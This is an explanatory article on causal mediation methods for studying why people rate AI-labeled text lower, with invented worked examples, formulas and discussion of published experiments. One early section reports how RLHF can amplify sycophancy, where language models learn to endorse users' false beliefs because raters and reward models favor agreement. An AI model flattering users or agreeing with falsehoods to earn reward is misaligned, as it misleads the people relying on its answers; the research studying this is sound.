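# Using causal mediation methods to explain how people rate AI outputs

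## What an experiment on AI ratings observes and what it must infer

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for working out how a cause produces a known or suspected effect. Researchers who study how people judge AI-generated text need such methods because people often rate the same text, word for word, lower when they learn that an AI wrote it. Learning this must have changed something in the readers, most likely a belief about the text or whoever produced it. It is hard to find out which belief lowered the rating.

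Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosing that AI had a part in the writing lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, and nothing the team tried reliably shrank the penalty, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The researchers' explanation is that readers find a machine's story less authentic and so enjoy it less. Other studies suggest that a label can change several beliefs at once, any of which might help explain lower ratings. In a University of Michigan study, Zhu and Molnar showed AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people. Those who knew that an AI had written the message thought the sender lazy and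 insincere, while those who believed that a person had written the same words thought the sender genuine and thoughtful. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a probability sample of UK adults, in which the label made an article seem less accurate. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that the label changed how long readers thought a story had taken to write.

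Each of these beliefs needs a different remedy. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, a guide for social scientists, says that knowing a mechanism helps people find other ways to cause or prevent an outcome. If readers mark down an AI-labeled article because they expect errors, a publisher could have an editor check the facts and tell readers about the check. Fact-checking would do little for someone who dislikes an apology because nobody took the trouble to write it.

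Developers also use human ratings to train AI models, not only to compare them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how people choose between model answers and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The language model can therefore learn whatever traits sway the raters. Lambert's examples include wordiness and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user), and he considers wordiness easier to detect and correct.

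Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. If, on prompts where the user holds a false belief, the reward model gives a higher average score to answers that endorse the belief than to answers that correct it, even light training against that reward makes the language model endorse false beliefs more often. They trace this gap to raters who favor agreement, and their remedy is to add a penalty on agreement to the reward. A developer can apply the penalty without knowing why raters like agreement, but needs to know why in order to get better ratings. Raters need a way to check facts if they mistake an agreeing answer for a correct one, but they need different instructions if they see the error and reward the pleasant tone anyway.

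### The parts of a mediation claim

An invented study makes the terms concrete. All its numbers are made up. A researcher gives one short text to 400 raters. A computer picks 200 of them at random and tells them that an AI wrote the text, and it tells the other 200 that a person did. Every rater then reports, on scales from 1 to 7, how much care went into the text and how good it is. The mean quality rating is 4.3 under the AI label and 4.9 under the human label, so the AI label lowers it by 0.6. (That is about twice the average penalty in the experiments of Raj and colleagues, since 6.2% of 4.9 is 0.3.)

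The *treatment*, T, is what the researcher varies: 1 for the AI label and 0 for the human label. The *outcome*, Y, is the quality rating. A *mediator*, M, is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome, and the proposed mediator here is the rater's belief about care. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. A path diagram draws each causal claim as an arrow:

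```
T → M → Y      label → belief about care → quality rating
T → Y          label → quality rating, by every other route
M ← U → Y      a confounder, such as a rater's generosity
```

Some raters are generous and give high marks to everything. Generosity alone would make care ratings and quality ratings correlate across the 400 raters, even if beliefs about care did not influence judgments of quality. No arrow runs from U to T because a computer chose the labels, so a rater's generosity could not affect them. The same diagram applies to treatments other than labels. In work on sycophancy, for example, the treatment is whether an answer agrees with the rater.

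### What randomizing the label secures

Suppose that one rater saw the AI label and gave the text a 4. Whether the label mattered to her depends on what she would have given under the human label. Statisticians write the two ratings as Y(1) and Y(0) and call them *potential outcomes*. The effect of the label on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Four of the 400 raters might look like this:

| Rater | Label shown | Y(1), rating under the AI label | Y(0), rating under the human label | Y(1) − Y(0) |
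|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | 4 | ? | ? |
| B | human | ? | 5 | ? |
| C | AI | 5 | ? | ? |
| D | human | ? | 4 | ? |

Every row is missing a value, and recruiting more raters only adds rows with missing values. Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

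Showing each rater both labels in turn reveals the label's effect on that rater only if two conditions described by Holland hold. The first, temporal stability, is that the rating under a given label doesn't depend on when the rater gives it. The second, causal transience, is that neither the earlier label nor the act of rating changes the later rating. A light switch meets both conditions well enough, but a reader can hardly do so. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants gave their impressions of a text's author, then learned that AI had generated or edited a stated percentage of the text, and then answered the same five questions again. This design measures how people revise an opinion. It doesn't show what they would have thought had they known about the AI from the start, because they had already read the text and answered the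 questions when they learned of it.

Holland's statistical solution gives up on the single rater and estimates an average. The target is the *total effect*, the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all raters, which equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). The researcher sees Y(1) only among raters with the AI label and Y(0) only among the rest. If raters had picked their own labels, AI enthusiasts might have chosen the AI-labeled text and rated it kindly, and the gap between the groups would have mixed their enthusiasm with the effect of the label. Random assignment makes the label independent of both potential outcomes, so each group's average can stand in for the average of all the raters. Writing E for an average:

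E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Everything on the left is observable, and in the invented study it equals 4.3 − 4.9 = −0.6. Statisticians therefore say that randomization *identifies* the total effect. The estimate is still subject to chance error. With a standard deviation of 1.4 in each group, close to the spread of the real ratings in *Know Your Author*, the standard error is 1.4 × √(2/200) = 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.87 to −0.33.

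An effect is always relative to some alternative, as Holland stresses, and the choice of alternative can change its sign. Todasco and Cesare presented the same AI-generated stories with a human author line, an AI author line or no author line, and the average evaluations were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.20 compared with the human label but raised them by 0.15 compared with no label. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but that is only weak evidence against a penalty. A rough 95% interval around the −0.20, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, which includes a penalty of the size that Raj and colleagues found.

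Randomization also makes groups comparable only as they were originally assigned. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people and dropped 46, nearly all because they could not correctly recall the author label. These failures were more common among people who read one of the two stories under the human label (27%, against 12% in the other groups). If people who forget the label differ from people who remember it, and forgetting depends on the label, the remaining groups are no longer quite comparable. Todasco and Cesare had preregistered the exclusion rule, so they did not choose it to suit the result, but the exclusions could still make the groups differ.

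### Three questions inside one explanation

"The AI label lowers ratings because readers think that an AI takes less care." Whoever explains the invented result this way has taken a position on three separate questions:

- Does the label change the belief?
- Does the belief change the rating?
- How much of the label's effect on the rating passes through the belief?

Randomizing the label lets researchers test whether it changes the belief, by the same argument as for the total effect. Each rater has two potential beliefs, M(1) and M(0), and the difference in mean care ratings between the groups estimates the average of M(1) − M(0), provided that the scale measures the belief. Todasco and Cesare, for example, asked readers how long the author had spent writing and refining the story. The geometric mean of their estimates was 148 minutes under the human label and 6 minutes under the AI label.

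Establishing whether the belief changes the rating is much harder, because nobody assigned the beliefs. In the same study, readers who guessed longer writing times enjoyed the story more, with a correlation of 0.37 among the 78 who saw the AI label and gave a usable estimate. The label cannot explain this correlation, since all 78 saw the same one. Readers could enjoy a story more because they respect the effort behind it, but a general fondness for AI could also raise both answers, or readers could infer long labor from a story they liked. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the example of children who love math, who study more and also do other things that improve their grades, so studying and grades would be correlated even if studying had no effect. Interpreting the 0.37 as causal requires assuming that, among comparable readers with the same label, the belief is as good as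 random. This assumption is part of what statisticians call sequential ignorability. Todasco and Cesare do not claim that the belief changes the rating, and they call for experiments that manipulate perceived effort directly. Such experiments help, although *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even they cannot overcome certain threats specific to mediation analysis.

The share of the effect that passes through the belief needs a definition before anyone can estimate it. Write Y(t, m) for the rating that a person would give under label t while holding belief m. The *indirect effect* under the AI label is then

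Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)),

the change in the rating when the AI label stays in place and only the belief switches, from the one the rater would have held under the human label to the one she holds under the AI label. The rest, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the *direct effect*, and the two add up to the total. The trouble is the term Y(1, M(0)). A rating missing from one row of the table at least has counterparts in other rows, where raters saw the other label. No rater supplies Y(1, M(0)), because it combines the AI label with the belief that the same person would have formed under the human label. As Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) point out in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, this quantity is unobservable even in principle.

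A label can change a belief, and the belief can change ratings, without any of the label's effect passing through the belief, because the two changes may occur in different raters. Suppose that for half of the raters the AI label cuts perceived care by 2 points, but care plays no part in how they judge quality. The other half add 0.6 to the quality rating for every point of perceived care, but they credit AI and human authors with equal care. On average, the label lowers perceived care by 1 point, and a point of care adds 0.3 to the rating. Multiplying these averages gives an effect through care of −0.3, half of the total, even though the true indirect effect is zero for every rater.

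Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and rule out a mechanism because the average belief did not change. Suppose that some raters think an AI more careful than a person and find careful prose dull, while an equal number think an AI careless and value care. The label would then lower every rating through its effect on belief, yet leave the average belief unchanged. EGAP describes a similar pattern in how voters respond to news of corruption. Blackwell and colleagues prove that, in a randomized experiment, researchers cannot establish or rule out a mechanism just by testing whether the treatment changes the mediator on average. To rule one out, they must assume that the treatment moves the mediator in only one direction, so that an average change of zero means that nobody's belief moved. Researchers often rely on such tests without stating this assumption. Of 161 recent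 articles in three leading political science journals that tested a mechanism quantitatively, only 16 used formal mediation analysis.

Todasco and Cesare made an exploratory estimate of the indirect effect by the usual method of multiplying two regression slopes. For one of their two stories, the AI label (compared with the human label) changed enjoyment on a seven-point scale by −0.99 through perceived writing time and by +1.11 through everything else, for a total near zero. The AI label may carry a large hidden bonus that offsets a penalty for low effort. A more mundane possibility is that perceived time and enjoyment share a cause. The estimated slope from time to enjoyment would then be too steep, and the label's very large effect on perceived time would turn that excess into a large negative indirect effect. The direct effect would have to be positive to bring the total back to nearly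 zero. Randomizing the label cannot distinguish these two explanations.

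## The indirect effect as psychologists estimate it

Psychologists usually estimate an indirect effect by fitting two linear regressions and multiplying two of the slopes. The first regression predicts the mediator from the treatment, and the second predicts the outcome from both:

M = i₁ + aT + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + e₂

Here i₁ and i₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ are the parts of each person's answers that the equations don't explain. In the invented study, the slope a is the difference in mean care ratings between the two groups. The slope b is the difference in quality ratings that goes with one extra point of care among raters who saw the same label, and c′ is the difference in quality ratings between the two labels among raters who gave the same care rating.

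Putting the first equation into the second shows how the pieces fit together:

Y = (i₂ + bi₁) + (c′ + ab)T + (be₁ + e₂)

The number multiplying T is now the total effect, c, so c = c′ + ab. Psychologists estimate the indirect effect with the product ab, which they call the *product of coefficients*, and the direct effect with c′.

Suppose the mean care rating in the invented study is 4.2 under the AI label and 5.0 under the human label, so a = −0.8, and suppose b = 0.5. The indirect effect is then −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The total effect was −0.6, which leaves a direct effect of −0.2. If these effects are causal, the AI label lowers the text's rating by 0.4 points because raters think less care went into it, and by another 0.2 points for other reasons.

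When every regression uses data from the same raters, ordinary least squares makes c equal c′ + ab exactly, whatever caused the ratings. If care had no influence on quality, and the slope of 0.5 arose only because generous raters scored both higher, the software would print the same −0.4 and −0.2. A causal interpretation therefore requires sequential ignorability. It also requires b to be the same under both labels. If raters give care more weight when they judge a machine, researchers can add the product of T and M to the second regression and use the slope for the AI label to calculate the indirect effect under that label.

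### From Baron and Kenny's steps to the bootstrap

For many years psychologists tested mediation with a routine that Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out in 1986. The researcher first shows that the treatment affects the outcome, then that it affects the mediator, and then that the mediator predicts the outcome with the treatment in the same regression. Finally, the researcher compares c with c′. If the treatment's effect shrinks when the mediator is added to the regression, the researcher calls the result partial mediation, and if the effect disappears, full mediation.

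None of these steps tests the product ab itself. Michael Sobel had published a standard error for it in 1982:

SE(ab) = √(a² × SE(b)² + b² × SE(a)²)

If care ratings in the invented study have the same within-group standard deviation as quality ratings, 1.4, the standard error of a is 0.14 and that of b is about 0.043. Sobel's formula then gives a standard error of 0.078 for the indirect effect. The indirect effect is about five standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to −0.25.

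This interval assumes that estimates of ab would follow a symmetrical bell curve if researchers repeated the study many times. Estimates of a and b roughly do, but their product does not. When chance makes both slopes too steep, the product moves further from its true value than when chance makes both too shallow by the same amount, so the distribution has a longer tail on the side away from zero. With 400 raters the skew hardly matters. With 50 raters and the same slopes, Sobel's interval would run from −0.83 to +0.03, which includes zero, while an interval that allows for the skew would run from about −0.90 to −0.01, which does not.

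A bootstrap estimates the shape of the distribution from the data. The computer draws 400 raters at random from the 400 in the study, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps each rater's label, care rating and quality rating together. It fits both regressions to the new sample, multiplies a by b, and repeats the procedure, often 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the products form the confidence interval. Andrew Hayes's PROCESS macro, a free add-on for the statistics programs SPSS, SAS and R, fits the regressions and runs the bootstrap with a single command. The bootstrap accounts only for chance error. If a confounder inflates b in the original sample, it inflates b in nearly all the resamples too.

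Methodologists have also largely dropped Baron and Kenny's first step, because an indirect effect can exist without a total effect. The effects along two routes can cancel, as they nearly did in Todasco and Cesare's estimates for one of their stories, and a researcher who stopped after finding no total effect would miss both.

### Authenticity in the creative-writing experiments

Raj and colleagues ran 16 preregistered experiments, with 27,491 participants in all, that show what this procedure can contribute. Each participant read one short text and then rated it. A computer chose the text and whether the participant would learn that an AI or a person had written it. In the first five experiments, participants rated creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7. From the sixth on, they rated the text's appeal on a scale made up of several questions.

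In an even earlier experiment, described in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) showed 1,383 people fictional and factual stories written by ChatGPT. The label made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. The team later left this pilot out of the 16 because half of its texts were non-fiction. Including it hardly changes the pooled result, according to the *Online Appendix* to the published article.

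The penalty averaged 6.2% but varied considerably between experiments. On the appeal scale, it was 0.49 points in one experiment and a statistically unreliable 0.15 in another. It did not depend on weak machine writing, since it also appeared in the last experiment, where the texts were five winning stories from a magazine's competition. Readers rated these stories 0.39 points lower whether they believed that an AI had written them alone or that a person had written them with AI.

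*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Raj as saying that the team tried to "break" the effect. The team changed the narrator, the emotional tone and the characters, who in some versions were aliens or robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence. They also had readers first study an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities. None of these changes reliably removed the effect.

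Two of the attempts seemed to work at first, in opposite directions. In one, the researchers described the AI as a tool that people use, and the gap between the labels vanished because readers marked down the human author who had used the tool, from 5.70 to 5.22, while the AI's score barely changed. In the other, they gave the author a name, a gender and a picture, and the gap grew from 0.15 to 0.66 points, but two further experiments did not reproduce that growth.

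The team skipped the mediation analysis in the experiment where the gap grew because the label had no significant effect when the author had no name or picture. This reasoning follows Baron and Kenny's first step, which requires a significant total effect before testing for mediation. But readers who saw the AI label in that experiment thought the author understood human feelings less well (a correlation of −0.40), and that perception was associated with lower appeal, so the researchers could still have estimated an indirect effect.

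Eight of the 16 experiments measured how authentic the text seemed. Three used a single question. The later ones used a scale of several questions, whose answers agreed fairly well. In three of these later experiments, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement that usually runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.83 and 0.85. The table gives results for those three. The indirect effects are the products of the published slopes, and their intervals come from Sobel's formula.

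| Experiment | Raters | a, label → authenticity | b, authenticity → appeal | Indirect effect, ab (95% interval) | Direct effect, c′ | Total effect, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3d | 909 | −0.573 | 0.588 | −0.34 (−0.47 to −0.20) | 0.004 | −0.333 |
| 3e | 908 | −0.469 | 0.641 | −0.30 (−0.45 to −0.16) | 0.012 | −0.288 |
| 5a | 856 | −0.618 | 0.650 | −0.40 (−0.55 to −0.25) | −0.017 | −0.418 |

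*All effects are for the version of each experiment without extra information about the author.*

Two of these columns estimate causal effects, because the label was randomized. Barring chance, the AI label lowered both the appeal of the text and the authenticity that readers reported. The slope b may not be causal, because the experiments did not randomize how authentic readers found a story. The direct effect c′ also depends on b, since it equals c − ab. If a common cause, such as some readers rating everything generously, accounted for half of the slope in experiment 3d, the true indirect and direct effects would each be about −0.17. The evidence for the abstract's claim that authenticity mediates the penalty is therefore weaker than the evidence that the penalty exists.

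Researchers who use this method don't always find mediation. Experiments 3d and 3e also measured whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity. The label had no detectable effect on that feeling, and the feeling did not predict appeal, so the product was close to zero. A feeling of threat is a judgment about oneself, though, and most measures of how readers saw the text or its author did pass the test. In experiment 5a, the label's effect also lost significance when the team controlled for how much readers liked the author, how human the author seemed, or how well the author seemed to understand feelings. The *Online Appendix* explains that the team chose to emphasize authenticity because it passed wherever they measured it and because they found it the most elegant explanation. The regressions neither support nor undermine the second reason, which is a judgment about theory.

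### Full mediation and the share explained

The direct effects in the table are so close to zero that all three results would count as full mediation under Baron and Kenny's procedure. That label suggests that authenticity explains the whole penalty, but it rests on a failure to detect a direct effect, and small or noisy studies often miss an effect even when one exists. In experiment 3d, the 95% interval around the direct effect runs from about −0.17 to +0.17, so as much as half of the penalty could bypass authenticity even if the regression is otherwise correct.

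In the invented study, whether the researcher reports full or partial mediation depends on the sample size, even though a third of the penalty is direct in both cases. With 400 raters, the direct effect of −0.2 has a standard error of 0.13, so it is not significant and the researcher would report full mediation. With 1,600 raters and the same slopes, the standard error would fall to about 0.06, so the direct effect would be significant and the researcher would report partial mediation.

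If a scale measures authenticity with noise, the regression will usually underestimate b and include some of the indirect effect in c′, so full mediation can look partial. The direct effect can also be near zero because two omitted routes cancel each other out.

The *Online Appendix* uses the old criterion in its summary, which reports that controlling for authenticity made the penalty insignificant in every experiment that measured it. Its tables show one exception, experiment 1d, where a significant penalty of 0.14 points on creativity remained. It would be wrong to treat this exception as a failure of the authenticity explanation, or the insignificant results as proof of it. The estimates differ less between experiments than the labels "significant" and "insignificant" suggest.

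Some researchers avoid the two categories by reporting the *proportion mediated*, ab/c. In the invented study it is −0.4/−0.6, or 67%. This looks like a share of a whole, but it can be negative or exceed 100%, and it swings wildly when the total effect is small. Experiment 1c, with 2,753 participants, asked about eight possible mediators and tested each in its own regression. For stories told in the third person, the AI label lowered quality ratings by 0.213. The published slopes imply the following:

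| Perception of the text | Indirect effect on quality | Direct effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | −0.446 | +0.233 | 209% |
| Authenticity | −0.203 | −0.010 | 95% |
| Humanness | −0.180 | −0.034 | 84% |
| Emotional response | −0.144 | −0.069 | 68% |
| Meaningfulness | −0.134 | −0.079 | 63% |
| Profundity | −0.127 | −0.086 | 60% |
| Worth | −0.103 | −0.110 | 49% |
| Story | −0.099 | −0.115 | 46% |

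The indirect effects estimated separately for the eight perceptions add up to more than six times the penalty. The perceptions overlap heavily (meaningfulness and emotional response correlate at 0.77), so the estimate for each one includes variation that it shares with the others. Researchers use models with several mediators to try to divide the effect among them.

Taken literally, the result for effort means that if readers had thought the AI's story took as much effort as a person's, they would have rated it 0.23 points higher than the person's. Todasco and Cesare's estimates for perceived writing time had the same pattern. As with those estimates, b may be inflated here, since the label reduced perceived effort by 1.2 points, far more than it reduced any other perception on a comparable scale. Reporting the indirect and direct effects in points on the rating scale, each with an interval,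 is more informative than converting them into a percentage.

### Several ratings from one person

Each participant in the creative-writing experiments rated one text, but many studies of AI outputs, and nearly all commercial annotation, collect several ratings from each person. Statisticians call such ratings *nested* within raters. They are not independent, because a generous rater tends to rate every output generously.

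Suppose each of the 400 raters in the invented study judged five texts under the same label, and stable differences between raters account for 40% of the variance in ratings. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.4 = 2.6. The 2,000 ratings then compare the two labels about as precisely as 770 independent ratings would. Ignoring this would make the confidence intervals much too narrow.

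Ratings also cluster by text. Most of the later creative-writing experiments used only three texts each, and adding more readers would not show whether the result holds for other texts. The team addressed this by writing new texts for many of the experiments. A statistical solution is a *mixed-effects model*, which can give each rater and each text its own baseline and let the effect of the label vary across raters and texts.

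Nesting helps mediation analysis when the same person rates outputs under both conditions, because researchers can subtract one set of answers from the other and so remove a stable habit of giving high marks. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used such a design in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* to study trust in AI predictions. In August 2026, they recruited 128 people and showed them seven charts, each meant to explain how an AI model had reached a prediction or what drives its predictions in general. Everyone saw all seven charts both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the order of the two conditions was random. After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

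The researchers first analyzed the 1,782 complete assessments with a mixed-effects model that gave each participant a separate baseline. The written explanations raised understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26. Letting the effects vary between participants too made the confidence intervals about 60% wider, but both effects remained significant. Because the model treats the seven charts as a fixed set, its results may not generalize to other charts.

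For the mediation analysis, they averaged each person's answers within each condition and took the differences. Writing ΔM for the change in a person's understanding and ΔY for the change in trust, the two regressions become:

ΔM = a + e₁

ΔY = c′ + bΔM + d(M̄ − average M̄) + e₂

M̄ is the person's average understanding across both conditions. These equations have no T because each difference is already a comparison of the two conditions. Therefore, a is the average change in understanding, and the direct effect c′ is the predicted change in trust for someone whose understanding is average and did not change between conditions.

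Truss and colleagues estimated a at 0.351 and b at 0.682, which gives an indirect effect of 0.239. The total effect on trust was 0.255, leaving a direct effect of 0.016. They bootstrapped by resampling whole participants 10,000 times, so that each person's answers stayed together, and got a 95% interval of 0.115 to 0.380 for the indirect effect. Sobel's formula, applied to their published estimates, would have given a narrower interval of 0.14 to 0.33. Among the 75 participants who passed every attention and honesty check, the indirect effect was 0.287. In an earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations by an older model, it was 0.254.

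Subtraction removes only what stays the same in a person. Someone who enjoyed the written explanations might have rated both understanding and trust higher, which would produce a positive b even if understanding had no influence on trust. The content of the explanations makes this a serious possibility. The one for a circuit-board inspection model mentioned that charts of this kind had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the model even if they don't understand it, so a direct effect would not be surprising, but its estimate is almost zero. Truss and colleagues caution that they measured understanding but did not manipulate it, and that the indirect effect does not by itself establish a causal mechanism.

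The order of conditions is also a problem. People who read the explanations first may remember them when they later see the charts alone, and the effect on understanding did depend on the order. Counterbalancing spreads this influence across both conditions but does not remove it.

### How many raters a small indirect effect needs

An indirect effect is the product of two slopes, so it can be very small even when neither slope is negligible. Suppose an AI label lowers perceived care by 0.4 points and each point of care adds 0.15 to the quality rating. The indirect effect is then −0.06 on a seven-point scale. With standard deviations of 1.4, a study needs about 480 raters for an 80% chance of detecting both slopes, and a bootstrap test of the product needs roughly the same number. If both slopes were half as large, the study would need about 1,900.

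If care is the only route, the total effect is also −0.06, and detecting it with the same probability would take about 17,000 raters. Detecting the indirect effect takes fewer because each slope is several times larger than their product and so is easier to distinguish from noise. This is another reason not to require a significant total effect first. But the smaller sample is enough only because the researcher assumes that b is causal, an assumption the test of the total effect does not require.

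A treatment that changes the belief greatly, as the AI label changed guesses about writing time in Todasco and Cesare's study, can also make b harder to estimate. Researchers estimate the slope b from differences among readers who saw the same label, and a label with such a large effect accounts for much of the variation in the belief. If it accounted for 80%, a study would need five times as many raters to estimate b as precisely as it could if the belief varied just as much but were unrelated to the label.

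Researchers should therefore plan the sample around whichever slope is harder to detect. Extra raters will narrow the interval around ab, but they won't remove the bias if generosity or liking has inflated b.

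## Sequential ignorability, the assumption behind a causal reading

Psychologists estimated indirect effects by multiplying regression slopes for years before James Robins and Sander Greenland first defined the indirect effect without reference to a regression, in 1992. Robins and Greenland noted, however, that experiments cannot in general measure the quantity they had defined. According to Judea Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), researchers then neglected it for nine years, until Pearl published conditions for estimating it. Those conditions determine whether the product of the slopes, ab, can be interpreted causally.

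### Natural indirect and direct effects

Pearl named the two quantities the *natural indirect effect* (NIE) and the *natural direct effect* (NDE):

NIE(t) = E[Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))]

NDE(t) = E[Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))]

NIE(1) and NDE(0) are the indirect and direct effects defined earlier, averaged over all raters. The natural indirect effect, NIE(t), is the average change in the rating when the label stays at t and each rater's belief switches from M(0), her belief under the human label, to M(1), her belief under the AI label. The natural direct effect, NDE(t), is the average change when the label switches from human to AI and each rater keeps M(t), the belief she would hold under label t. The effects are called "natural" because each rater holds a belief she would form herself, rather than one a researcher sets for everyone.

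The total effect equals NIE(1) + NDE(0), and it also equals NIE(0) + NDE(1). These splits differ if the label changes how much a belief counts, which statisticians call a *treatment–mediator interaction*. Suppose that in the invented study a point of perceived care adds 0.3 to the quality rating under the human label but 0.5 under the AI label, perhaps because readers take a person's care for granted. The AI label still lowers perceived care by 0.8 points and the rating by 0.6. Then:

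NIE(0) = −0.8 × 0.3 = −0.24, which leaves NDE(1) = −0.36

NIE(1) = −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.40, which leaves NDE(0) = −0.20

NIE(1) is the relevant effect for a publisher who must keep the AI label. It is the amount ratings would rise, here 0.4, if readers thought the text had been written with as much care as they expect from a person. NIE(0) is how far a human author's ratings would fall if readers thought she had taken as little care as they expect from an AI.

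With the product of label and belief added, the second regression becomes:

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + kTM + e₂

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) derives NIE(t) = a(b + kt) and NDE(t) = c′ + k(i₁ + at) from this model. In the example, b is 0.3, k is 0.2, i₁ is 5.0 and c′ is −1.2, so NDE(0) is −0.2. Treating c′ as the direct effect would overstate NDE(0) sixfold, because c′ in this model is the effect of the label on raters who gave care a score of zero, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

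The gap between the two indirect effects can be large. Pearl imagines a training program that raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. Doing that much homework raises a student's chance of passing the exam from 20% to 30% without the program and from 40% to 80% with it. The program lifts the pass rate by 46 percentage points. Without the program, the extra homework would lift it by only 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points. If the program ran but students did no extra homework, the gain would shrink by 0.35 × 40 = 14 points. Both figures are correct indirect effects, so a researcher has to say which one they are reporting.

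### The two conditions and the formula they justify

Imai and colleagues proved that ordinary data are enough to calculate these effects under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. Write X for the covariates that a researcher measures before showing the label, such as a rater's age or experience. The sign ⊥ reads "is independent of", and the bar reads "among raters with". The assumption has two conditions, given here with names that describe them:

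Ignorable label: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Ignorable belief: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

Both conditions must hold for every belief m, every set of covariate values x, and every combination of the labels t and t′. The label is ignorable if, among raters with the same covariates, the label a rater sees is independent of the beliefs she would hold and the ratings she would give under either label. The belief is ignorable if, among raters with the same covariates who saw the same label, the belief a rater holds is independent of how she would rate the text under any given label and belief, as if beliefs had been assigned at random within each such group.

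The theorem also requires that every belief that occurs has some chance of occurring under both labels. Labels that change beliefs drastically, as Todasco and Cesare's labels changed guesses about writing time, can make this requirement hard to meet. To estimate NIE(1) in their study, a researcher needs to know how people rate an AI-labeled story that they think took as long to write as a person's story. If hardly anyone in the AI group thinks so, the regression estimates that rating by extending a straight line from the ratings of readers who guessed a few minutes.

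Under sequential ignorability, the average of Y(1, M(0)), the rating that no rater supplies, is:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | T = 1, M = m, X = x] × Pr(M = m | T = 0, X = x) × Pr(X = x)

Σ means a sum over all values. The researcher takes the ratings from the AI group and reweights them by how common each belief is in the human group. Suppose that raters can only call the invented text careful or careless, and that there are no covariates. Under the AI label, 30% call it careful and rate it 5.0 on average, and the other 70% rate it 4.0, so the mean is 4.3. Under the human label, 70% call it careful, so the reweighted mean is 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 4.7. NIE(1) is 4.3 − 4.7 = −0.4. The mean rating under the human label is 4.9, so NDE(0) is 4.7 − 4.9 = −0.2. When the relations are linear and there is no interaction, the same calculation gives ab and c′.

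The proof turns the unobservable average into the observable one in six steps, each applied within a group of raters with the same covariates.

1. Sort the raters by their human-label belief M(0) and average within each belief. This gives E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m], weighted by Pr(M(0) = m), and requires no assumption.
2. Look only at raters who actually saw the human label: E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m, T = 0]. The ignorable label permits this.
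3. Drop the restriction to raters whose belief is m: E[Y(1, m) | T = 0]. This uses the ignorable belief, with t′ = 1 and t = 0.
4. Switch to raters who saw the AI label, E[Y(1, m) | T = 1], and take the weights from the raters who saw the human label. Both moves use the ignorable label.
5. Among the AI-label raters, look only at those who hold belief m: E[Y(1, m) | M(1) = m, T = 1]. This uses the ignorable belief again, now with t′ = t = 1.
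6. Replace the potential values with observed ones, since a rater who saw the AI label and holds belief m gives the rating Y(1, m).

The last step also relies on an assumption, implicit in the notation, that the rating can depend on what the rater believes but not on how she came to believe it.

### Why a random label is not enough

When a computer assigns the labels at random, the label is ignorable by design, even without covariates. The beliefs still come from the raters, so anything that affects both a rater's belief and her rating can violate the other condition, that the belief is ignorable. Imai, Keele and Tingley, in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, stress that researchers cannot test this condition directly with the observed data, however many covariates they collect.

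Leniency, or generosity with marks, is the obvious threat in rating studies because it makes b too steep. A good mood on the day of the study would do the same. Attitude to AI could distort b in another way, because it probably matters much more under the AI label. People who admire AI may think it more careful and also like the AI-labeled text more, but their admiration would not affect how they judge the human-labeled text. The slope would then be steeper under the AI label, and the regression would show an interaction even if care counted equally under both labels.

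A rater's skill in the subject could bias b in either direction. An expert who spots errors will rate both care and quality lower, which makes b too large. But an experienced writer may know how much work a plain paragraph takes and so rate its care highly, while holding its quality to a stricter standard than a novice would. This second pattern makes b too small and can hide a real indirect effect.

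Even if a study had none of these confounders, step 3 of the proof would remain a problem. It concerns the rating someone would give under the AI label and the belief the same person would form under the human label. These belong to two incompatible situations, or "worlds", so nobody can observe both in the same person. Statisticians call this part of the assumption *cross-world independence*.

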